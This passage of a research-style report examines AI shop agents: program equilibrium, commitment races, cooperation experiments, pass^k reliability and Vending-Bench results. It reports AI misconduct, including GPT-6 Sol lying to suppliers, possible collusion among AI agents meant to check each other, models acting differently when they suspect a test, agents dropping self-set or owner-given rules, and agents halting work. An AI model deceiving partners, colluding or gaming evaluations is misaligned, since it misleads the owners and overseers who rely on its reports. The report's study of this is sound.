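Both sides sometimes have to commit at once. Suppose the shop sends its money at the same time as the seller ships the coffee. The seller saves $60 by not shipping and the shop saves $80 by not paying, whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, although both would prefer that neither did. If the seller binds itself to ship unconditionally, the shop can still keep its $80, so the seller needs a way to commit to shipping only if the shop pays.

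Conditional promises can contradict each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two retailers each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The remedy is to make each promise depend on the other promise as written rather than on the action that results from it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorcing couple who can hire flexible or tough lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer without fear of exploitation, and doing so is never worse than the alternatives.

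Tennenholtz (2004) had already expressed this idea in code in *Program Equilibrium*. Each side submits a program to act for it, and a computer runs each program with the other's text as input. Suppose both submit "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". The texts match, so the shop pays and the seller ships. If the seller submits anything else, the shop's program withholds the money, and the seller makes at most $0 instead of $20. The shop would likewise lose its $30 by switching. Neither side can gain by changing its program alone, so the two programs form an equilibrium even though the shop and seller trade only once.

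The same method supports many other bargains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Kalai and colleagues' theorem also covers outcomes that need coordination. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of their paper, gives the example of two firms and a market with room for one. A lone entrant earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms randomise separately, each can expect at most about 2.8. If they toss a coin for the market, each can expect 5. To make the toss fair, each firm's commitment device includes a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum decides who enters. Neither firm can bias the result through its choice of number. Each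 firm can also choose not to commit.

Tennenholtz's program is brittle because it defects even when the other program differs from it only in harmless wording. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. Their FairBot reads the other program and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

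Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *P* existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make *P* true. Reading the two programs is enough to prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem *P* itself has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a program that cheats it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which takes advantage of those programs.

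Simulation is an alternative to proof. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that usually simulates the other program and copies its response. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, which ends the chain. At ε = 0.05, this takes about 20 steps on average. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the method suits programs that are hard to interpret, but with three players the number of simulations can grow without limit. Each simulation then starts nearly two more on average.

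### Can agents read each other?

Each of these methods requires access to the other agent's program. Tennenholtz's program needs the other's exact text, FairBot needs the source code and enough time to find a proof, and Oesterheld's program needs a copy it can run. All three also require that the program examined be the one that later acts.

Language-model agents rarely meet these conditions. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are often secret. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deployed model that outsiders can query but not inspect. Publishing the weights wouldn't help FairBot much, because nobody knows how to use them to prove what the model will do in a negotiation. Identical weights also don't show that two agents will both cooperate, because the agents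 may have opposite instructions. And someone can alter an agent after the inspection, perhaps by editing one line of its prompt.

Simulation is the most practical of the three. If the seller handed over a copy of its agent, including its prompt, notes and tools, the shop could run it a hundred times and count how often it delivered. The copy might still behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested.

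Partial information may be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. The programs were small and formal, so the result shows what partial transparency can do in principle but is only weak evidence of how much transparency a language model would need.

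### Smart contracts and the experiments

The shop doesn't need to read the seller's model if it can read the program that controls the money. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them according to its code, which nobody can change unless the code allows it. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) links smart contracts to program equilibrium because contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect one another. The seller's agent could lock its $75 bond in a contract, and the shop's agent could check the terms by reading perhaps a page of code. However, the contract controls only the money inside it and can't detect whether the coffee arrived.

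Several research groups have given language models commitment devices in games where code enforces every contract perfectly. These games therefore test whether agents can design and use a contract, but they do not show how anyone would enforce it outside the game.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, let GPT-4 agents choose the penalty in contracts with fixed wording. In one game, two coconut sellers earn $20 each if both charge a low price and $10 each if both charge a high one. If their prices differ, the high-priced seller earns $30 and the other earns nothing. GPT-4 proposed a $15 penalty for charging the high price, which is enough because any penalty above $10 makes the low price more profitable. It then reasoned that it should charge the low price even if its rival refused the contract, which would earn it nothing against a selfish rival.

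Contracts raised total earnings by 200% in the prisoner's dilemma, by 40% in a game about contributing to a common fund, and by 33% in Harvest, where agents must leave some apples unpicked so that more will grow. Each setup had only five to ten runs. The agents did worse when they had more contract terms to choose, and GPT-4 sometimes agreed to a limit on picking apples, then exceeded it and paid the penalty.

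Wyse and colleagues tested whether the way a contract is written matters. In their game, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board and pay for each square with a chip of its colour. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. They can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but without a contract 32% of those payments failed because the partner refused or had run out of chips. In the contract version, the players negotiate which squares each will cover, a separate model turns the agreement into structured data, and code transfers the chips automatically.

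Across six models, coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a coded one. When the contract was in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted it at every turn, both finished in only 46% of games. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal, but agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed and accepted fewer additional trades, often on the grounds that the contract already covered them. Each model played only against itself, mostly once per board.

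In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies across the same four dilemmas, using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They told each model to maximise its own points. The scores below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, from 0% if everyone cheats to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Remedy | How it worked | Share of gain |
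|---|---|---|
| None | One game, no commitments | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | New partners each round; agents also see whom a partner dealt with | 23% |
| Reputation, own record only | New partners each round; agents see only a partner's record | 32% |
| Repetition | Same partners, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediator | Agents may let a third party choose for them under published rules | 70% |
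| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

In theory, each of these remedies can support full cooperation. Reputation did worst, partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Reputation is therefore a poor basis for trust between current agents, even without the problem of replaceable names. Under repetition, the models did about equally well whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. This is consistent with the threshold derived above, since all three are higher than the 50% required by the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma. Only a test below 50% would show whether the models respond to the threshold.

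Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. Repetition, mediators and contracts then reached 99% or more of the possible gain. Without any remedy, cooperation almost vanished. The study ran each combination of models only three times, so its averages are more reliable than its results for particular pairs. None of the three experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

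### Threats, collusion and commitment races

Commitments that help the parties can hurt everyone else. Kalai and colleagues note that when every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become each seller's best strategy, so customers can end up paying high prices despite an apparent guarantee of low ones. Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. If transparency helps such agents cooperate, a designer may want them to know less about each other.

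An agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. A wholesaler's agent could bind itself to cutting off any shop that refuses a price rise, even if losing the shop would cost the wholesaler money. A shop's agent that considers only the consequences from that point on will give in. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that such agents will therefore hurry to commit before others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve, but they crash if both throw out their wheels at the same moment.

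Two agents can make incompatible commitments about price. Suppose coffee costs a wholesaler $700 and is worth $1,000 to a shop. The wholesaler's agent commits to accepting no less than $900, while the shop's agent commits to paying no more than $800. No sale follows, although any price between $700 and $1,000 would have benefited both. Good intentions may not prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define a fair bargain differently, so each later regards the other as the bully.

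To the objection that a capable agent would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment, Kokotajlo replies that an agent that stops to think gives the other side time to commit first. To the objection that people seldom make or carry out ruinous threats, he replies that software may be able to bind itself more firmly than people can, by changing its own code, and that reputation may restrain it less. He says these are strong claims that he holds weakly, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one. Language models are also hard to read, which makes the problem less likely for now, since an agent that can't prove it will deliver coffee can't easily prove it will carry out a threat. Smart contracts remove that protection when the threat concerns money locked inside them.

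Proposed solutions are still tentative. An agent might refuse to look at the other side's commitments until it has made its own, so that threats can't influence it. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* began with this idea, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw and now defends only a way to keep small overlaps between the two sides' demands from ending in disaster. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points to "safe Pareto improvements", restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off. In the coffee example, the two agents might agree beforehand to trade at a random price between their limits if those limits clash. Both would do better at any such price than with no sale, but an agent that no longer fears a clash may set a more extreme limit, so the rule would also have to remove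 that incentive.

The owner of an ordinary shop can avoid much of the danger by restricting what the agent may commit to. The owner could let the agent post a bond or promise a payment, but not bind itself to punishing anyone, and could have its price limits expire after a day. Two agents whose limits clash could then try again the next day.

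## How is an agent's reliability measured over long runs?

An agent that makes the right decision almost every time can still go wrong in nearly every long run. Suppose a shop agent makes 3,000 decisions in a year and gets each one wrong with a probability of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, its chance of a year without any is

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A test made up of single decisions would score the same agent at 99.9%. To have an even chance of a clean year, it would need to make only one error in about 4,300 decisions.

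Most of those decisions don't involve deposits. If suppliers ask for a deposit 60 times a year, an agent that breaks its $200 limit on 0.1% of requests has a 94% chance of keeping to the limit all year. At 1%, the chance is 55%. A tester therefore needs to know how often the rule applied as well as how often the agent broke it.

Real errors also tend to cluster. An agent that loses its rule during compaction may break it on every later request. Two agents could both average three lapses a year even if one lapses a few times in most years and the other lapses thirty times in one year out of ten and never in the rest. Only repeated full-length runs would show the difference.

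### One success or all successes

Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense for code, because a programmer can test several versions and keep one that works. A shop can't do the same with payments to a supplier, so it needs to know the chance that all k attempts succeed, or pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced this measure in 2024 with τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers while following a company's policies.

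For an agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@k is almost exactly 100% and pass^k is 43%.

Since testers don't know p, they run a task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

An agent's estimated pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If it succeeds in nine of ten runs, its estimated pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%, because half of the possible groups of five include the failed run.

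The tester calculates this for each task and then takes the average. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, while another has a 50% chance of success at every task. Both succeed in 50% of attempts, but pass^8 is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. Averaging the success rates first would hide this difference. An owner could still use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do.

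### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench 2, the Andon Labs simulation, tests an agent on one long task instead of many short ones. According to Andon Labs, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

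The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and orders from them by email. New messages arrive overnight. Goods go to a storage room, and the agent uses its tools to move them to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent must collect cash from the machine. It also has tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

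Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even a trusted supplier can go out of business. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock does not count toward the score, as the agent's instructions state. The table gives selected average balances from September to November 2026, with the spread across five runs where available.

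| Model | Average final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 are six-run averages from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 come from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which ranks Fable 5.2 twelfth on the full leaderboard.

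Small gaps in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are $245 apart, far less than the spread of either model's results, so another five runs could easily reverse their order. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about twice the larger of their spreads, so it is much more likely to be real. All the models could still earn much more. Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's balance.

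Earlier agents failed at this task in stranger ways. In the first Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its business, saw that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up. Andon Labs notes that the leading models on the second version use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices.

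An agent's final balance doesn't show whether it kept its rules. Two agents could both finish with $10,000, one after refusing to pay any large deposits and the other after paying twenty to suppliers that happened to deliver. Breaking a rule raises the balance when it makes money, and misconduct can raise it too. Andon Labs therefore also reads the agents' emails and reasoning, which is how it found that GPT-6 Sol had lied to suppliers.

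### What a bank balance leaves out

Two newer simulations measure more of what happens during a run. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models ¥100,000 and a simulated year to run up to four online shops. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Fixed rules set each supplier's prices and determine whether it accepts an offer, and a language model only puts the decisions into words. In Vending-Bench 2, a language model plays the suppliers, so their prices vary between runs and a persuasive agent may talk them into unrealistic discounts. Differences between runs are therefore much more likely to come from the agent in *E-Commerce Bench*. However, its fixed rules make it somewhat less realistic, since real suppliers can be persuaded.

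Fan and colleagues ran each model five times. Besides final assets, they measured bargaining, spending on fraudulent suppliers, the largest fall in assets, profit per tool call, returns caused by high prices, and whether the agent learned from earlier purchases. Final assets alone would not show how easily an agent was cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol made by far the most money, finishing with ¥1,431,000 on average, but 18.5% of its spending on orders went to fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with ¥259,000, and 0.12% of its spending on orders went to such suppliers.

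Averages also hid bankruptcies. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, ¥702,000, although two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any sales revenue had cleared. Three survivals in five runs give an estimated pass^2 of 3/10, meaning that an owner who opened two such businesses would have about a 30% chance that both would survive the year. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five runs, but it describes the risk better than the average does.

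Some of the cash problems look avoidable. Sales revenue is held in escrow for nine days and then stays in a platform wallet until the agent withdraws it, while bills are paid from the bank account. The agents' bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 mornings in total, and on 66 of them the wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall. A self-imposed rule to withdraw cleared money every day might have prevented many of these overdrafts.

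The learning measure is the most direct test of whether an agent uses what it learned from earlier orders. Once a supplier has sold an item for ¥110, the agent knows that the supplier will go that low. Fan and colleagues calculated how much more the agent paid on each repeat order than its best earlier price, then compared the result with the same prices in random order. Sixteen of the 18 models did worse than random, meaning they tended to get their good prices early and pay more later. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model from the Alibaba team that built the benchmark, scored best.

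Forgetting is one possible reason. The scaffold deletes the oldest messages as the context window fills. Each agent can keep 20 notes outside the window, but only 2.1% of all tool calls involved notes, and Qwen3.5-Plus never wrote one. Fan and colleagues couldn't distinguish forgetting from other explanations, such as agents retaining what they had learned but not using it.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep working at all. The agent runs an online shop that buys each item from a supplier only after a customer has ordered it. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan security deposit, and can act twice a day for 365 days. Price changes show up quickly, but a refund or bad review may arrive long after the decision that caused it. Product data and demand come from 98,843 real listings on a Chinese wholesale site.

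Eight models each ran an online shop three times under each of two scaffolds, for 48 runs. Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,610 yuan. The best combination of model and scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max with a scaffold called Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average. The same model made only 20,660 yuan with a simpler scaffold, so the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. A plain program followed a few rules every day to check the shop, remove problem products and refill empty slots from the market report. It made 24,480 yuan, more than six of the 16 combinations.

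Shi and colleagues measured persistence as the share of decision periods in which the agent used at least one of the shop's tools, and reported the worst 30-day stretch of the year. The people scored 100% and the agents between 10.6% and 99.4%. More persistent agents did not always earn more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.4% with the simpler scaffold but made more money with Hermes, where it scored 66.1%.

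The logs show that the opening calculation is too simple in treating errors as independent. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. It acted on this belief for most of the year, cutting its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. With 83 days to go, a Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered the end date and stopped filling empty slots, and it noticed the error only after the supposed last day had passed. A Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. The Qwen agent's mistake lasted only a few days, but the Opus and Kimi agents' mistakes each affected months of later decisions. The Opus agent was also quite consistent, so it would score well on a test that measured only consistency, even though it was following a bad rule.

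### Do simulations predict real conduct?

Agents running real shops face requests that no demand formula would produce. Andon Labs says customers of its office vending machines can message the agent to ask for new products or place custom orders. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where one Claude agent ran the business and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A simulation that offers only ordinary wholesale goods would not have tested whether the agents would make such purchases.

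Andon Labs has since given agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, but the published results are limited. Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a page that collects news about the company, reports that agents named Luna and Mona have managed physical retail. Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed business deals, but it has also lost money on an event that it treated as publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether Mona made a profit. Nobody can run the same café through the same year repeatedly to see how much was luck, so these businesses are more useful for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

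Another weakness of simulations is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In a November 2026 statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench and had read the paper about it. The model believed that supplier failures and customer complaints were there to test it, and it suspected that some of its trading partners were fake. It placed small orders without bulk discounts, and Andon Labs thinks this caution partly explains its low balance. It also paid 40% more for goods and had trouble with its memory.

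Andon Labs' critics replied that the model was right. The benchmark does contain dishonest suppliers, and Andon Labs does publish misconduct despite telling the agent it will be judged "solely" on its balance. This is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The same post ranks Fable 5.2 clearly first on a broad index of AI ability, so the model's poor result may be weak evidence of how it would run a shop it believed to be real.

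Testers also can't correct for awareness by assuming that it always makes agents more careful. In a talk whose slides were published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs warned that models behave differently in simulation. In its example, the earlier Claude Fable 5 justified skipping a payment partly by saying that its customers were simulated. Awareness thus seems to have made one model timid and another less willing to pay. Andon Labs proposed more realistic simulations or tests in the real world. Testers could also compare how an agent behaves in runs where it mentions a test and runs where it doesn't, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it.

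### Recording rule-keeping directly

A direct test of the $200 rule would need a record like this invented one:

| Request for advance payment | Was the rule in the context window? | What the agent paid | Rule kept? | Reason the agent gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12: $450 | Yes | $200 | Yes | The limit |
| Day 40: $300 | No, a summary had dropped it | $300 | No | None |
| Day 77: $400 | Yes | $200, then $200 the next day | Unclear | Each payment was within the limit |
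| Day 103: $600 | Yes | $600 | No | The discount ended that day |

The tester would keep the rule exactly as the agent wrote it, with the time of every change. The exact wording matters for the payments on day 77 because "Never prepay more than $200 to a supplier that has not yet delivered" could refer to each payment or to the total, and the agent has an interest in choosing the looser reading. The timing matters because raising the limit when no large payment is pending is an ordinary revision, while raising it a minute before a $600 payment looks much more like a lapse.

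The list of occasions when the rule applied has to come from emails and payment records, because an agent that has forgotten its rule won't record them. Some of the offers should also be good ones, so that the tester can see what the agent gives up by following the rule and whether it still does so when breaking the rule would benefit it.

The lapses on days 40 and 103 need different fixes. On day 40 the agent needed its rule restored, but on day 103 it had the rule and paid anyway. Similarly, Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The agent's stated reason helps to tell the cases apart, though it may be an excuse the model produced after deciding to pay.

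A perfect record is strong evidence of reliability only if it covers many requests. Suppose an agent receives 60 requests in a simulated year and keeps the rule every time. If lapses are independent, an agent that breaks the rule 4.9% of the time would still have a perfect record in one year out of 20. Ruling out a lapse rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests without a lapse, or 50 simulated years. Based on Andon Labs' figures for a Vending-Bench year, 50 years would cost about $5,200 in model fees for GPT-6 Sol and $40,500 for GPT-6 Astra.

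## Do agents keep the rules they set for themselves?

Direct evidence on whether agents keep their own rules about money is scarce. The best-documented case is a single incident in which an agent in an office shop announced that it would stop giving discounts and was giving them again within days. Controlled experiments mostly test whether agents follow goals they are given, or rules that come from a person or a document. Tests that use only an owner's orders can't show whether an agent treats its own rules as more or less binding than those orders.

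### Discounts in Project Vend

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers asked for discounts over Slack, and the agent handed out many discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes. Anthropic reported that the agent was offering codes again "within days".

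The agent set this rule itself, although a customer had supplied the reason for it. The customers were the same people when the discounts came back, so the reason still held and this looks like a lapse. The cause is unclear, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent recorded the plan with its note-taking tool or whether the plan was in the context window when the next customer asked. Either of two problems could have brought the discounts back. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, and it also calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase.

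Anthropic and Andon Labs made many changes for the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 and rewrote its instructions. They added customer records, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let the agent collect money before it ordered. They also required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, and gave it a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

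After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, which suggests that it was enforcing the rule the first agent had dropped. But Cash also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it. The fall in discounts therefore overstates how well the shop was protecting its income. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, and thinks the shop may have become profitable despite having Cash as its manager.

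Anthropic ranks the required procedures among the most effective changes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the changes overlapped, no comparison shop received only one of them, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Neither phase tested a spending limit, because the agent couldn't pay and a person had to complete every purchase.

Agents broke rules from their owners in a similar way. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake among the agents running the company's vending machines. In the company's experience, reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, but it gives no count of how often this helped.

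### Stated rules and stored plans

An announcement like the shop agent's may have little effect on its later conduct unless the text appears in its context again. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models how they handle 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests in new conversations that did not include their answers. The study tested refusals rather than decisions about money, but the models did state the rules themselves. Their conduct matched those rules 80% of the time for o4-mini, 55% for GPT-4.1, 29% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 25% for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, said it would refuse every request in the religious proselytising category, then refused none.

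These scores need some care because o4-mini's excludes 13 categories for which it gave no clear rule, and DeepSeek-V3.1 helped judge the answers despite being one of the four models tested. Also, a model that describes its own policy is predicting its behavior, which is different from resolving to act in a certain way. Rewording the requests also affected the results. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of the reworded ones, which included 20 versions of each original. A shop agent's rule against "deposits" might fail in the same way when a supplier asks for a "reservation fee".

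If a model forgets what it decided to do, the scaffold can store the decision and remind it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* describes an experiment with this approach in a puzzle game. A language model proposed goals and experiments, and ordinary code turned them into a plan, stored it, and supplied it when the agent chose its next move. The experiment measured abandonment as the share of steps at which the agent neither took the planned action nor aimed at the planned target. That share was 0 with the plan store on and 1 with it off.

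That difference is the largest the scale allows, but it comes from one game, with three runs per condition. A more serious problem is that when the store was off, the code still worked out a plan, hid it from the agent and then scored the agent as having abandoned it. The result shows that the agent didn't come up with the same plan unaided, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have abandoned a plan it knew. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level, so it's also unclear whether keeping to the plan did any good.

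A storytelling study offers better evidence for a separate memory. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate 100 interactive stories while a second model, playing a character, tried to break the plot. The narrator had to respect the plot rules it was given and the facts it had established itself, such as a locked door. GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but only 42% of its stories were free of contradictions after 20 turns.

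Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini cut the share of stories that broke a plot rule from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%, probably because the memory's summaries left out such details. A shop agent with this memory might keep its $200 limit but overlook the message that the coffee had arrived. The improvement on plot rules may also be smaller than it looks, because each story ended at its first confirmed contradiction, and some ended over a different kind of contradiction before they could break a plot rule. Pressure from the player also mattered a good deal. When the player cooperated, Ma and colleagues found broken plot rules in 9% of stories without added memory.

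### Long conversations

Gamage found that compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% to 33% in long conversations, but the finding is narrower than it sounds. Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. The models investigated a website failure under eight formatting rules, which they read in a policy file at turn 2, and later had to write a long report on the incident. Gamage tracked each rule separately for only four models. The table shows how often one of them, Mistral Large 3, complied with each rule, based on 30 trials per figure.

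| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

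So the fall from 73% to 33% applies only to the ban on bullet points. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell sharply, but models mostly kept following the other three prohibitions. Models habitually use bullet points and code blocks in long technical reports, so the final request probably made those two rules the hardest to keep. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its replies at every stage. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules under the same conditions.

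Gamage suggests that models keep following requirements because each reply that complies leaves an example in the conversation for the model to copy, whereas following a prohibition leaves none. By the same reasoning, breaking a prohibition does leave an example. If a model uses bullet points after being told not to, they remain in the conversation when it writes later replies.

An earlier experiment tested copying more directly, with given goals and simulated money. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four 2024 models in charge of a share portfolio. They gave each model a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, then used emails and news stories to push it toward the opposite goal. The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the proportion of the budget that the agent invested in line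 with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other completely reduced drift significantly in every case. While designing the test, Arike and colleagues noticed that blunt demands influenced the agents less than appeals to their helpfulness, such as an email about what pension funds needed.

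Strong wording was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to change course. In a second test, agents pursued profit as a temporary step for up to 64 simulated quarters, then had to return to cutting emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after longer temporary phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but under pressure after the longest phase, it kept many shares it no longer had any reason to hold.

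To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift mostly became much smaller, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they filled the record with nonsense replies under the agent's own name, the agents increasingly copied the nonsense. This suggests that agents drift because they copy their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports something similar in two small models that managed simple resources. The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps, then began to repeat their own moves or to maximise one quantity and neglect the rest, even though the whole history was still in their context.

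For a shop agent, copying past actions would work much like Ainslie's precedents. One $450 deposit in the visible history could make another more likely, even if the agent can still read the $200 rule. After a lapse, it may therefore be better to clear the history and restate the rule than to continue with both visible.

### Rules that stand in the way of the task

In a business, the pressure to break a rule often comes from the job itself. An agent with a rule against paying in advance may have empty shelves and find that the only wholesaler with stock wants $450 upfront. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 97 office tasks that could be finished only by breaking a rule the model had been given. For instance, a payment might need two signatures but have only one, with nobody available to add the second. The agent could do part of the work and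 report back, or break the rule and finish.

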